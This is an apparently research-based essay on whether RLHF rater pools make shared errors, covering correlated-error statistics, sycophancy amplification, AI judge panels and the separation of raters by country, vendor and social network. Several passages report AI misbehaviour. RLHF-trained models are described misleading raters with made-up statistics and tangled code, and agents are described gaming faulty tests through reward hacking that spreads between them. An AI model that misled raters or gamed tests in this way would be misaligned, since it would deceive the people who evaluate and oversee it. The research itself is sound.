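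Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, said in a comment quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. That seems too strong, since OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The ratings can help find bad answers even if they are a poor guide to which pleasant answer is best.

### What carries over to paid pools

Open voting gives an attacker advantages that a paid pool doesn't. A voter on Arena can skip 65 pairs out of 66 without penalty, whereas a paid rater who did that would soon lose the job. Arena publishes its scores, so the attacker can see whether the attack is working and what a normal vote looks like. A paid rater normally sees neither the reward model nor the other raters' choices. Identity checks in paid pools also make extra accounts more expensive.

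Paid pools are weaker than open sites in one respect, because each person supplies far more of the data. The busiest raters in Anthropic's 2022 project each supplied a much larger share than any ordinary visitor to Arena could, so paid pools would also benefit from the limits that open sites use against bots.

The two-vote result doesn't carry over directly to training. First place on a leaderboard can change because of a tiny difference in score, but a chatbot trained on slightly different scores will usually behave only slightly differently. The finding that false votes can help a model that isn't in the comparison probably carries over, since a reward model also applies what it learns from one comparison to others.

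The GPT-4o episode is the most relevant to pools of paid raters, because no identity check would have prevented it. A developer can at least tell these raters what to look for, and OpenAI now has contractors rate ChatGPT's replies partly to make it flatter users less. But those contractors all work from the same instructions, including any mistakes in them.

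## Do separate raters make the same mistakes?

Paying several people to judge the same comparison only helps if they don't all get it wrong together. Suppose the members of a group judge independently, and each has the same chance p of picking the better of two options. In his jury theorem of 1785, Nicolas de Condorcet showed that if p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

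The theorem also works in reverse. If p = 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that even when members differ in competence, the majority in a very large group is almost certainly right if their average chance of being right is above one half, and almost certainly wrong if it is below. Small groups can be exceptions. Five members with chances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0 average only 0.48, but their majority is right 50.4% of the time.

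All of this assumes that people judge independently. *Aggregating Information by Voting* describes Condorcet's voters as people who "independently attempt to assess" the alternatives. But raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters never meet. For example, imagine a project where each rater has an 80% chance of being right on 80% of the comparisons, but only a 30% chance on the other 20%, which contain a confident, well-written mistake. Each rater is right 70% of the time on average. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority of 101 independent raters with that accuracy would almost never be wrong. Here, the majority gets nearly all the ordinary comparisons right and nearly all the deceptive ones wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time, and adding another hundred raters would barely change that.

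### The effective number of raters

The correlation between two raters' errors, ρ, is 0 if knowing one rater's mistakes doesn't help you predict the other's, and 1 if the two always err together. In the example above it is about 0.19, even though no rater copied another.

To see what correlation costs, suppose that each of k raters makes errors with variance σ² and that ρ is the average correlation between pairs of raters. The variance of the sum of their errors has k terms of σ², one for each rater, and k(k − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

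σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The average of n fully independent raters has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters, meaning the number of fully independent raters who would carry as much information as the actual ones:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between raters' errors (ρ) is 0.1, ten raters are worth 5.3 independent raters, and a hundred are worth 9.2. Adding raters brings the effective number closer to 1/ρ, which is ten in this case, but never above it.

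| Average correlation of errors | 10 raters | 100 raters | 1,000 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The statistician Leslie Kish set out the formula in 1965 for surveys that interview people in clusters, such as neighbours, who tend to give similar answers. In 1985 Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler applied the same reasoning to experts whose estimates share errors, and showed how quickly extra experts stop adding information. In 1992 Krishna Ladha extended the jury theorem to correlated votes. The theorem still holds for large groups if the average correlation is small enough.

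The formula is exact for averages but only a guide to majority votes, because ρ alone doesn't determine how often a majority is right. Kaniovski (2008) describes one model in which positive correlation makes a jury less accurate, and adding jurors can lower accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size. In a second model, correlation has no effect on accuracy.

A large group can get past the ceiling if ρ falls as the group grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that large groups using a suitable voting rule converge on the right answer as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small. If a developer hires 900 more people with the same habits as the first hundred, ρ does not change. Hiring people who make different mistakes would lower it. The next section covers whether recruiting from other countries or employers does that.

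### What careful raters get wrong together

People tend to believe a confident answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much this affects raters. The researchers had language models answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid those instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another scored their overall quality. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

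The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and contained fewer claims.

Carelessness doesn't explain this. The crowdworkers came from Prolific with perfect approval records, and ordinary quality filters would have kept all of them. In an earlier round, raters recruited the same way marked down planted answers to the wrong question over 97% of the time.

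The quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Refusing to answer lowered a quality score far more than getting a fact wrong did, which is a strange priority for training an adviser. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people approved of verbose, flawed answers, and another study in which training on votes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange produced longer but worse answers.

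Raters also tend to let a single error pass when the rest of a text is good. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined judgments of whether a summary is faithful to its source, which by the usual definition means that every sentence must be. Five language models checked the summaries sentence by sentence, and the paper compared the results with people's verdicts on whole summaries in four public datasets. In two of the datasets, the human verdicts followed the average sentence more closely than the worst one with all five models. In the other two, this held for three of the five.

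All five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, depending on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues then reviewed 78 of these sentences by hand and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Different teams had built the datasets with different raters, so the shortcut doesn't seem to come from one badly run project. However, Zhang and colleagues relied on language models to find the errors and checked only a small sample by hand.

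Raters also share a preference for answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) examined the HH-RLHF comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that raters were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs.

Agreement statistics, the usual check on a rater pool, can't reveal errors of this kind. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) sets out a common version, which treats each rating as a true value plus that rater's own noise:

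rating = τ + ε

The formula assumes that the noise ε is independent between raters and averages zero. If every rater also adds the same amount b because an answer sounds confident, the rating becomes τ + b + ε. The statistic cannot separate b from τ, so the shared error is counted as part of the true value. Raters therefore appear more reliable the more they share the error. To find b, a developer needs some answers whose quality it knows from another source, such as slow, expensive checking by experts.

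### Mistakes that come with the instructions

Some shared errors come from the developer. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote after reading a page of instructions with about eight examples. The most common word pattern in each set of instructions appeared in 73% of the examples on average, and in about 61% of what the crowdworkers then wrote.

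In one dataset, 36% of the examples shown to crowdworkers asked for somebody's name in similar words, and so did nearly 60% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote. Crowdworkers amplified the pattern in five of the 14 datasets. For two datasets, the researchers compared questions collected with and without examples. The pattern was much less common without them, so the crowdworkers had not all come up with it independently.

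These crowdworkers wrote questions and didn't compare answers, so the 61% doesn't carry over to preference data, though the mechanism very probably does. If the instructions for a chatbot project illustrate a good answer with three bulleted lists, raters in Manila and Milan may both start to favour bulleted lists. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of examples. This is a cheap way to make raters' errors more independent, and it requires no recruiting. However, raters who see different examples will probably agree less, so a vendor whose client judges it by agreement has a reason to avoid this method.

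### Why training finds the shared mistakes

A shared error in the ratings would be tolerable if the finished model only repeated it in proportion. RLHF can make it much larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard description of what RLHF does under ideal conditions. The procedure multiplies the probability of each answer by

exp(s × r)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score from the reward model and s is the strength of the optimization.

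A slight preference for agreement among raters can produce a model that nearly always agrees. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees with it in 20% of its answers, and 55% of raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model then scores agreement 0.2 higher than correction. The trained model agrees in 23% of its answers at s = 1, 41% at s = 5, 65% at s = 10, and 93% at s = 20.

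Errors that raters don't share, by contrast, can cancel out. If half the raters like semicolons and the other half dislike them equally, the reward model gives semicolons a score of zero. The multiplier is then exp(0), which is 1, so no amount of optimization changes how many semicolons the model writes. The algorithm makes high-scoring answers more common, but it doesn't search for human weaknesses as such. Once the reward model has averaged over many raters, the errors that still affect the scores are the ones that most raters share.

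Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one. More attempts led to more agreement with the user on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less on the rest, so optimization also strengthens what the raters get right.

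Raters can slightly prefer agreement on most comparisons without causing harm. Under Bradley-Terry, the outcome depends on the average of the log-odds, and lopsided votes weigh heavily in it. If 55% of raters prefer agreement on nine comparisons, each contributes 0.2, for a total of 1.8. A tenth comparison on which only 10% prefer it contributes −2.2, which makes the average negative and so favours correction. Raters who firmly reject blatant flattery can therefore offset a mild preference for agreement on many other comparisons.

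Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be greater in projects where raters write their own prompts, as raters did for HH-RLHF. Raters may prefer agreement because they share the user's false belief, which should happen most when the rater and the user are the same person. If the conjecture is right, having different people write the prompts and rate the responses would reduce sycophancy as well as make poisoning harder, but nobody seems to have tested this.

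A developer who knows about a shared error can correct for it. In the example above, subtracting 0.2 from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief would stop the amplification. Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient correction is always a penalty on agreement like this one. But the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and it doesn't correct shared errors that the developer hasn't noticed.

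Shared errors also make capture easier. Suppose 73% of honest raters prefer answer A. A coalition that always votes for B needs about 32% of all votes to tie. If B is worded more confidently and this lowers honest support for A to 55%, the coalition needs only about 9%. A company promoting its infant formula would get more from the rater accounts it controls on comparisons where the answer favouring its brand is already more persuasive.

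### Models that persuade without being right

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best-known test of what happens to real raters when a model trains against human approval. The researchers trained models with RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Then 35 people from the freelance platform Upwork judged the arguments, with three minutes for each, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Raters earned more for correct verdicts.

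| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's approval of the models' work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The trained models made up statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater would think of. The raters spent about as much time as before and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

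Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the task, made more errors after the models were trained than before, so replacing one rater with another from the same pool would probably not have helped.

The programming task also gives a rough estimate of how much honest people share their errors. Individual verdicts correlated at 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If two raters had only the truth in common, their verdicts would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. Removing the part that the truth explains leaves a correlation of about 0.5. At that level, however many raters there are, they count for no more than two independent ones. This is an extreme case, because the raters were students with similar training and most of them checked programs the same way, by running two or three simple tests.

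In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment's code. They found that training had truncated the long texts so much that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward models never received the texts. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little beyond how to sound correct. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

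Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes, with the full texts and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. With the shortened texts, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance, but the warning sign from the original experiment, a rising reward with falling accuracy, did not recur. The shortened texts therefore explain why the models learned so little, but probably not the rest of the original result. Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate and realistic, because human raters can't check everything either, though their paper doesn't mention this limit.

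Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they didn't repeat the part of the study with human raters. The experiment is now weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it is still decent evidence about people. When a model had been trained to sound convincing and had little chance to be correct, most raters made more mistakes, and in the same direction.

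### Nine AI judges that count as two

Because AI judgements cost so little, a developer might try to replace human cross-checking with a panel of models from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested such a panel, using nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as the right answer.

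The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes, and a ceiling of about 2.6 for any number of similar models. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on a task of choosing the better of two explanations, and on 1,000 preference comparisons with known answers:

| Task | Effective votes of the nine models | Majority accuracy | Expected if independent | Best single model |
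|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| Better explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Preference comparisons | 2.0 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The best single model did better than the whole panel on three of the four tasks. On the first set of sentence pairs, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce less than one such item. Each item had two possible wrong labels, and all nine models chose the same one on 29 of those 51. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, so its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

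Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.9. The best models tend to fail on the same hard items. Rewording the prompt made no real difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

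The "errors" on the sentence pairs may partly be differences of opinion. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 were among the third on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen a label that the paper counts as the panel's wrong answer. The models may just have a stricter idea of what counts as a contradiction. But the preference comparisons had known answers, and the effective number was even lower there. The age of the models is a stronger reason for caution, since most are well out of date and newer ones may share fewer errors.

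The paper also estimates that ten human raters are equivalent to 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent raters on the first three tasks, about twice the figures for the models. This estimate is rough because the data show how many of the hundred people chose each label for each item, but not which people. Kohli therefore simulated ten raters by drawing ten labels at random for each item, which loses any effect of what particular people have in common, such as a first language or an employer.

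More seriously, the right answer is defined as whatever most of those same people said. If 80 of the hundred fall for the same trick, the data record 80 correct answers and 20 errors. An error that most people share therefore can't show up in the human figure, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. Working backwards through the formula from the three estimates gives a human ρ between 0.08 and 0.16. The true value is probably higher for comparisons where one answer sounds better than it is.

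### When human raters consult the same chatbot

A pool of human raters loses part of its advantage if its members ask chatbots what to choose, because asking the same model again adds very little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven openly available models judge 250 answers to reasoning questions ten times each, under three prompts. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model's ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across the whole test, the median correlation between repeated judgements was about 0.7.

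These figures make it possible to estimate the damage to a large pool. Suppose that any two honest raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, that a chatbot's errors have the same correlation with a person's, and that all raters are equally accurate. Raters who pass on the verdict of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, and raters who use different chatbots have 0.4, close to Kohli's figure. The ceiling on the effective number of raters is then:

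| Share of raters who pass on a chatbot's verdict | All use the same chatbot | All use different chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| 33% | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.4 |

A few raters who cheat in this way do little damage. If a third of the pool cheats, which is about the share found in the 2023 studies of summary writing, the loss is serious, and more than half of it remains even if they use different chatbots. The first assumption may also be too optimistic. Developers trained these chatbots on human ratings, so the chatbots may well have learned to favour the same confident answers that mislead people, which would make their errors more like those of human raters.

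## Does separation by country, employer or social circle make raters independent?

Separating raters relies on much the same assumption as a software safety method that John Knight and Nancy Leveson, both computer scientists, tested in 1986. Engineers had proposed having separate teams write versions of the same critical program and combining the versions' outputs by vote, on the assumption that the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson reported their test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each version was run on a million test inputs. The versions were good, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independence predicts,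 and on two inputs eight failed together.

The students had worked separately from the same specification, and some inputs were simply harder to handle correctly than others. Eckhardt and Lee had worked out the effect of this a year earlier. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on a given input. Then

chance that two versions both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

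The same formula applies to raters. In the previous section's example, raters err on 20% of ordinary comparisons and on 70% of the deceptive ones, which make up a fifth of the total. The error rate θ therefore has an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, so even two raters who have never met both err on 13% of comparisons (0.3² + 0.04). If their errors were independent, only the first term would remain, and they would both err on 9%.

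Littlewood and Miller extended the formula in 1989 to versions from two different groups, A and B:

chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the comparisons that fool group A also tend to fool group B, so separation reduces shared error only to the extent that the groups find different comparisons difficult. Suppose one fifth of comparisons deceive raters in one country and a different fifth deceive raters in another. Two raters, one from each country, then err together on only 8% of comparisons, which is less than if their errors were independent. If the same comparisons deceive both groups, the figure is still 13%, and hiring abroad has not reduced shared error.

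### Country

No single state can order or intimidate all the raters if they live in many countries. This is a defence against one kind of capture, provided the raters live in the countries listed on their accounts. They may still share a language, an instruction sheet and a rating platform, and they always see the same two answers on the screen.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compared agreement within and between groups of raters. In one of its datasets, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 English-language social media comments for offensiveness, and each comment had at least three raters from each of eight world regions. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Alpha averaged 0.124 among raters from the same region (range 0.09 to 0.14) and 0.105 between raters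 from one region and those from the others (range 0.09 to 0.11).

People from the same region agreed slightly more than people from different regions, but agreement was low in both cases. The difference was largest in Sub-Saharan Africa, where people agreed with each other 1.36 times as much as they agreed with outsiders. There was no reliable difference in the Indian cultural sphere or the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries).

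Offensiveness has no answer key, so these ratings can't show how much of the agreement comes from shared mistakes and how much from people correctly recognising an insult. If it all came from shared mistakes, the formula for the effective number of raters would limit a pool from a single region to the equivalent of about 8.1 independent raters, and a pool spread evenly over the eight regions to 9.3, a small gain for a lot of recruiting. But if most of the agreement came from correct recognition, the shared error would be smaller to begin with, and mixing regions might remove a large part of it.

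Raters also divide along lines other than country. In *D3CODE*, the paper that describes this dataset in full, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) sorted the same raters into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. One group agreed more among themselves (0.18) than the raters of any region did. Members of another agreed less with one another (0.07) than with outsiders (0.10). Region divided raters more consistently than moral values did overall, but a developer could find differences of similar size within the United States. Prabhakaran and colleagues also examined safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 104 US-based raters, and found that white men agreed with one another 1.26 times as much as with everyone else, close to the 1.22 for Western Europeans in the international data.

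Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, applied the same statistical model to eight such datasets. They grouped countries into cultural zones, such as Latin America or Orthodox Europe, and calculated how much of the difference between individual raters the zones explain. On average, the zones explained about 5%, almost the same as for age, gender and ethnicity. They also counted the items that only one of four broad cultural groups would judge unsafe. The table leaves out one dataset in which 97% of raters came from a single zone.

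| What raters judged | Difference between raters that cultural zone explains | Items only one cultural group judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments (D3CODE) | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| Chatbot conversations, raters in the US and India | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| Chatbot conversations that the raters held themselves | 1.4% | Not measurable, one rater each |
| Hateful posts, raters of five nationalities | 0.4% | 11.1% |
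| Harmful topics, raters in eight countries | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Generated images, raters in the US and UK | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| Generated images with cultural content | 18.4% | Not measurable, separate items per culture |

The middle column concerns how strict a rater is in general, which varies far more between people within a culture than between cultures. The last column is more relevant to capture because it concerns particular subjects. For example, none of the eight raters from secular countries that value self-expression found an angry comment about the Catholic Church harmful, but all five from more religious countries did. A pool without those five would have rated it safe. However, a group needed only three votes on an item to count, so some of the splits must be due to chance. With a stricter threshold, the overall share falls from roughly 10% to 3%.

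### Different values are not fewer errors

These studies mostly measured values, and disagreement about values doesn't make raters less likely to share factual errors. Suppose a new mother asks a chatbot whether to follow her own mother's advice on feeding. Raters in Lagos and Lyon might prefer different answers without either group being mistaken. But if one answer confidently gives the wrong temperature for preparing formula, raters in both cities might still choose it because it sounds expert.

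When raters disagree because some of them have made errors, there is a right answer, and the majority can approach it as more independent raters vote. When they disagree because their values differ, adding countries is still worthwhile because it makes the pool more representative, but the result of the vote depends on how many raters the developer hired in each place.

Diversity of values can even make capture easier if the developer pools all the votes. Suppose 73% of raters in one country prefer answer A, and the developer recruits half the honest raters from a second country, where only 37% do. Honest support for A drops to 55%. As in the previous section's example, this lowers the share of votes a coalition needs to force a tie from about 32% to 9%. Counting the votes separately by country would avoid this, since each country's clear preference would stay visible.

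Values vary across borders. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on answers to an international values survey from 500 people in five countries. It identified a person's country correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the classifier could combine many slight differences across the whole survey. A rater makes one choice at a time, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show how much raters from different countries would differ on any one choice.

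Differences between countries look much smaller on single choices. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four chatbot answers to everyday requests, such as travel tips or writing help. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, for instance by being more secular or more traditional. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the two main value dimensions that the survey tested did not account for significant variation between countries.

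*Whose Norms?* (2026), a study of cultural norms, also found disagreement among people from the same country, who agreed least when they judged scenarios set there. This may be because foreigners share a simplified picture of a place, while locals know the exceptions. If so, hiring raters from many countries to judge questions about Brazil would increase agreement without improving accuracy.

In ordinary projects, raters may not get the chance to express different values. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same requests and checked sets of four answers, the most that raters usually see. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that put security ahead of self-expression. If a devout rater in Brazil and a secular rater in France both see two secular answers, they have to choose on other grounds, such as length or confidence,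 where they may well share the same weaknesses. When the researchers instead asked one model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the two figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so raters' judgments can be checked against each other. Most earlier projects with wide geographic coverage do not allow this. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries held their own conversations with 21 chatbots, and nobody else rated the same conversation.

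Geography affected the ranking of the chatbots in PRISM. A small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Africa, and a Llama model fell seven places in Asia. Yet random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings, so part of these shifts may be noise. When people of different backgrounds happened to ask the same question, such as whether God exists, they still disagreed about the answers.

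None of these projects had raters in several countries judge comparisons with known answers, so nobody has measured whether distance lowers the correlation of errors. Researchers could test this without much difficulty. They could take a few hundred comparisons in which experts have established the better answer, make half of the wrong answers sound authoritative, and check whether two raters from the same country choose the same wrong answer more often than two raters from different countries. Until someone does this, geographic separation is best regarded as protection against a single government and a source of different values, with any reduction in shared error unproven.

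### Employer

Kirk and colleagues found their participants through one recruitment platform, and Zhang and colleagues hired theirs through one data-labelling platform. Both pools included people from many countries, but in each case one organisation could have excluded people, changed the instructions or altered the records.

Using several vendors deals with that problem directly, but does very little against a coalition that recruits individual raters. Suppose three raters judge each comparison and each works for a different vendor. A corrupt manager who controls every rater at one vendor then has one vote in three and can never form a majority alone, though that vote still decides the result whenever the other two raters disagree. But if the vendors all recruit from the same labour market and a coalition has signed up 10% of the workers in it, the coalition holds about 10% of each vendor's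 raters and has a majority on 2.8% of comparisons, the same as with one vendor.

It is hard to tell how separate the vendors are, because the large technology companies don't disclose their suppliers. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they used. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written by Silva for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, compiles a list from press reports, union statements and company publications. The list links Amazon to 18 vendors and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. Together with Meta and Nvidia, these companies use at least 30 vendors.

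Based on these numbers, each company seems to spread its work across many vendors, but the companies seem to share a good many of them. Amazon and Google must share at least three of the 30 vendors on the list, because 18 and 15 add up to 33. The counts cover all kinds of data work, including labelling images for self-driving cars, so a company with 15 vendors may use only one to compare chatbot answers.

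Some vendors that look separate are connected through the same platform, and some rival developers use the same vendor. Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System platform connects directly to Appen, Clickworker and OneForma, among others. If a customer used it to hire through all three, the raters would have different employers, but the same software would hand out their tasks and record their votes. The Nairobi vendor Sama has contracted with Meta, OpenAI and many other technology companies (Koebler 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). Someone who captured Sama's management could have reached several rival developers at once.

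Workers can also connect vendors by registering with more than one. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many do, but they have good reason to, since a second vendor could fill the hours they spend waiting for tasks, often unpaid. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, who work for big technology companies through "complex webs of contractors". Two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. With large pools and random assignment, the same person will rarely get the same comparison twice. The overlap matters more for dilution, because a limit of 50 comparisons per rater becomes 150 for someone with accounts at three vendors.

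Ownership is another common cause that a list of vendors doesn't reveal. After Meta bought its 49% stake in Scale AI in June 2025, Google announced that it would cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from seeing its data and priorities. Google had accounted for about $150 million, or 20%, of Scale's revenue. Its departure shows that a customer took Meta's stake seriously, though Scale told SOMO that it "remains an independent company" and no evidence suggests that Meta tried to influence anyone's ratings. Silva counted at least nine other data companies in which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia had invested. Google, for example, obtained a board seat at Labelbox, which runs the rating platform Alignerr.

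The developer is the one common cause that adding vendors cannot remove. It writes the instructions and often has the power to make vendors follow them. According to Silva, a single client sometimes provides as much as 48% of a vendor's revenue. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. If a government or an owner captured the developer's management, vendors would pass the resulting instructions on to raters, who would have no way of knowing where they came from.

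### Social circle

Raters who don't know one another can't easily form a coalition, copy each other's choices or pass on a rumour about what reviewers want. But in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, Gray, Suri and colleagues concluded from interviews and fieldwork that online workers were connected to one another, though academic researchers had long assumed otherwise. Workers helped one another with paperwork, shared news of well-paid tasks and honest employers, and kept each other company.

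For *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Yin, Gray and colleagues posted a paid task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which more than 10,000 workers around the world reported whom they communicated with. Most of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons came from the same platform. A large share of the workers appeared to have no contact with others, while the rest formed a rich network. About 59% of those surveyed used at least one online forum for workers. In a much smaller survey, in *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks* (2014), only 13.5% of 59 workers used no such network. Those 59 had chosen an unusually complex task, so they were probably more committed than most.

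The map relies on what workers chose to report, so it probably misses some contacts. It also leaves out influences that workers share without talking to each other, such as reading the same forum post about which answers get approved. The forums matter more than private chats because one post can reach thousands of raters.

Researchers disagree about how contact affects accuracy. For *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as Swiss crime figures, five times in a row. Between rounds, some students saw no estimates from others, some saw the average and some saw every estimate. Students who saw others' estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't improve.

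Simon Farrell replied the same year that the individuals had become more accurate on average. Both findings can be true. If everyone moves halfway towards the group's average, that average and its error stay the same, but each person's distance from the average halves, so the typical individual estimate improves. A developer who looks only at the spread of the answers will think the group is twice as precise as before.

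Later experiments found that the shape of the network matters. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) repeated the exercise with 1,360 people. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average improved, because people who started close to the truth changed their estimates less than the others. When one person was connected to everyone else, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. In a rater pool, a popular forum moderator or a team leader with a busy Slack channel is therefore more of a concern than ordinary friendships, because an attacker could sway many raters by influencing that one person.

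Estimating a number is different from choosing between two answers, and these participants had no reason to cheat. The best evidence on how cheating spreads comes from AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which only forbidden tricks could pass. Of the agents who could see that a teammate's trick had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

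In a larger experiment, Vaid arranged agents in networks of 256 and planted one cheat in each network. Each agent saw the recent work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating spread even when it was caught. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

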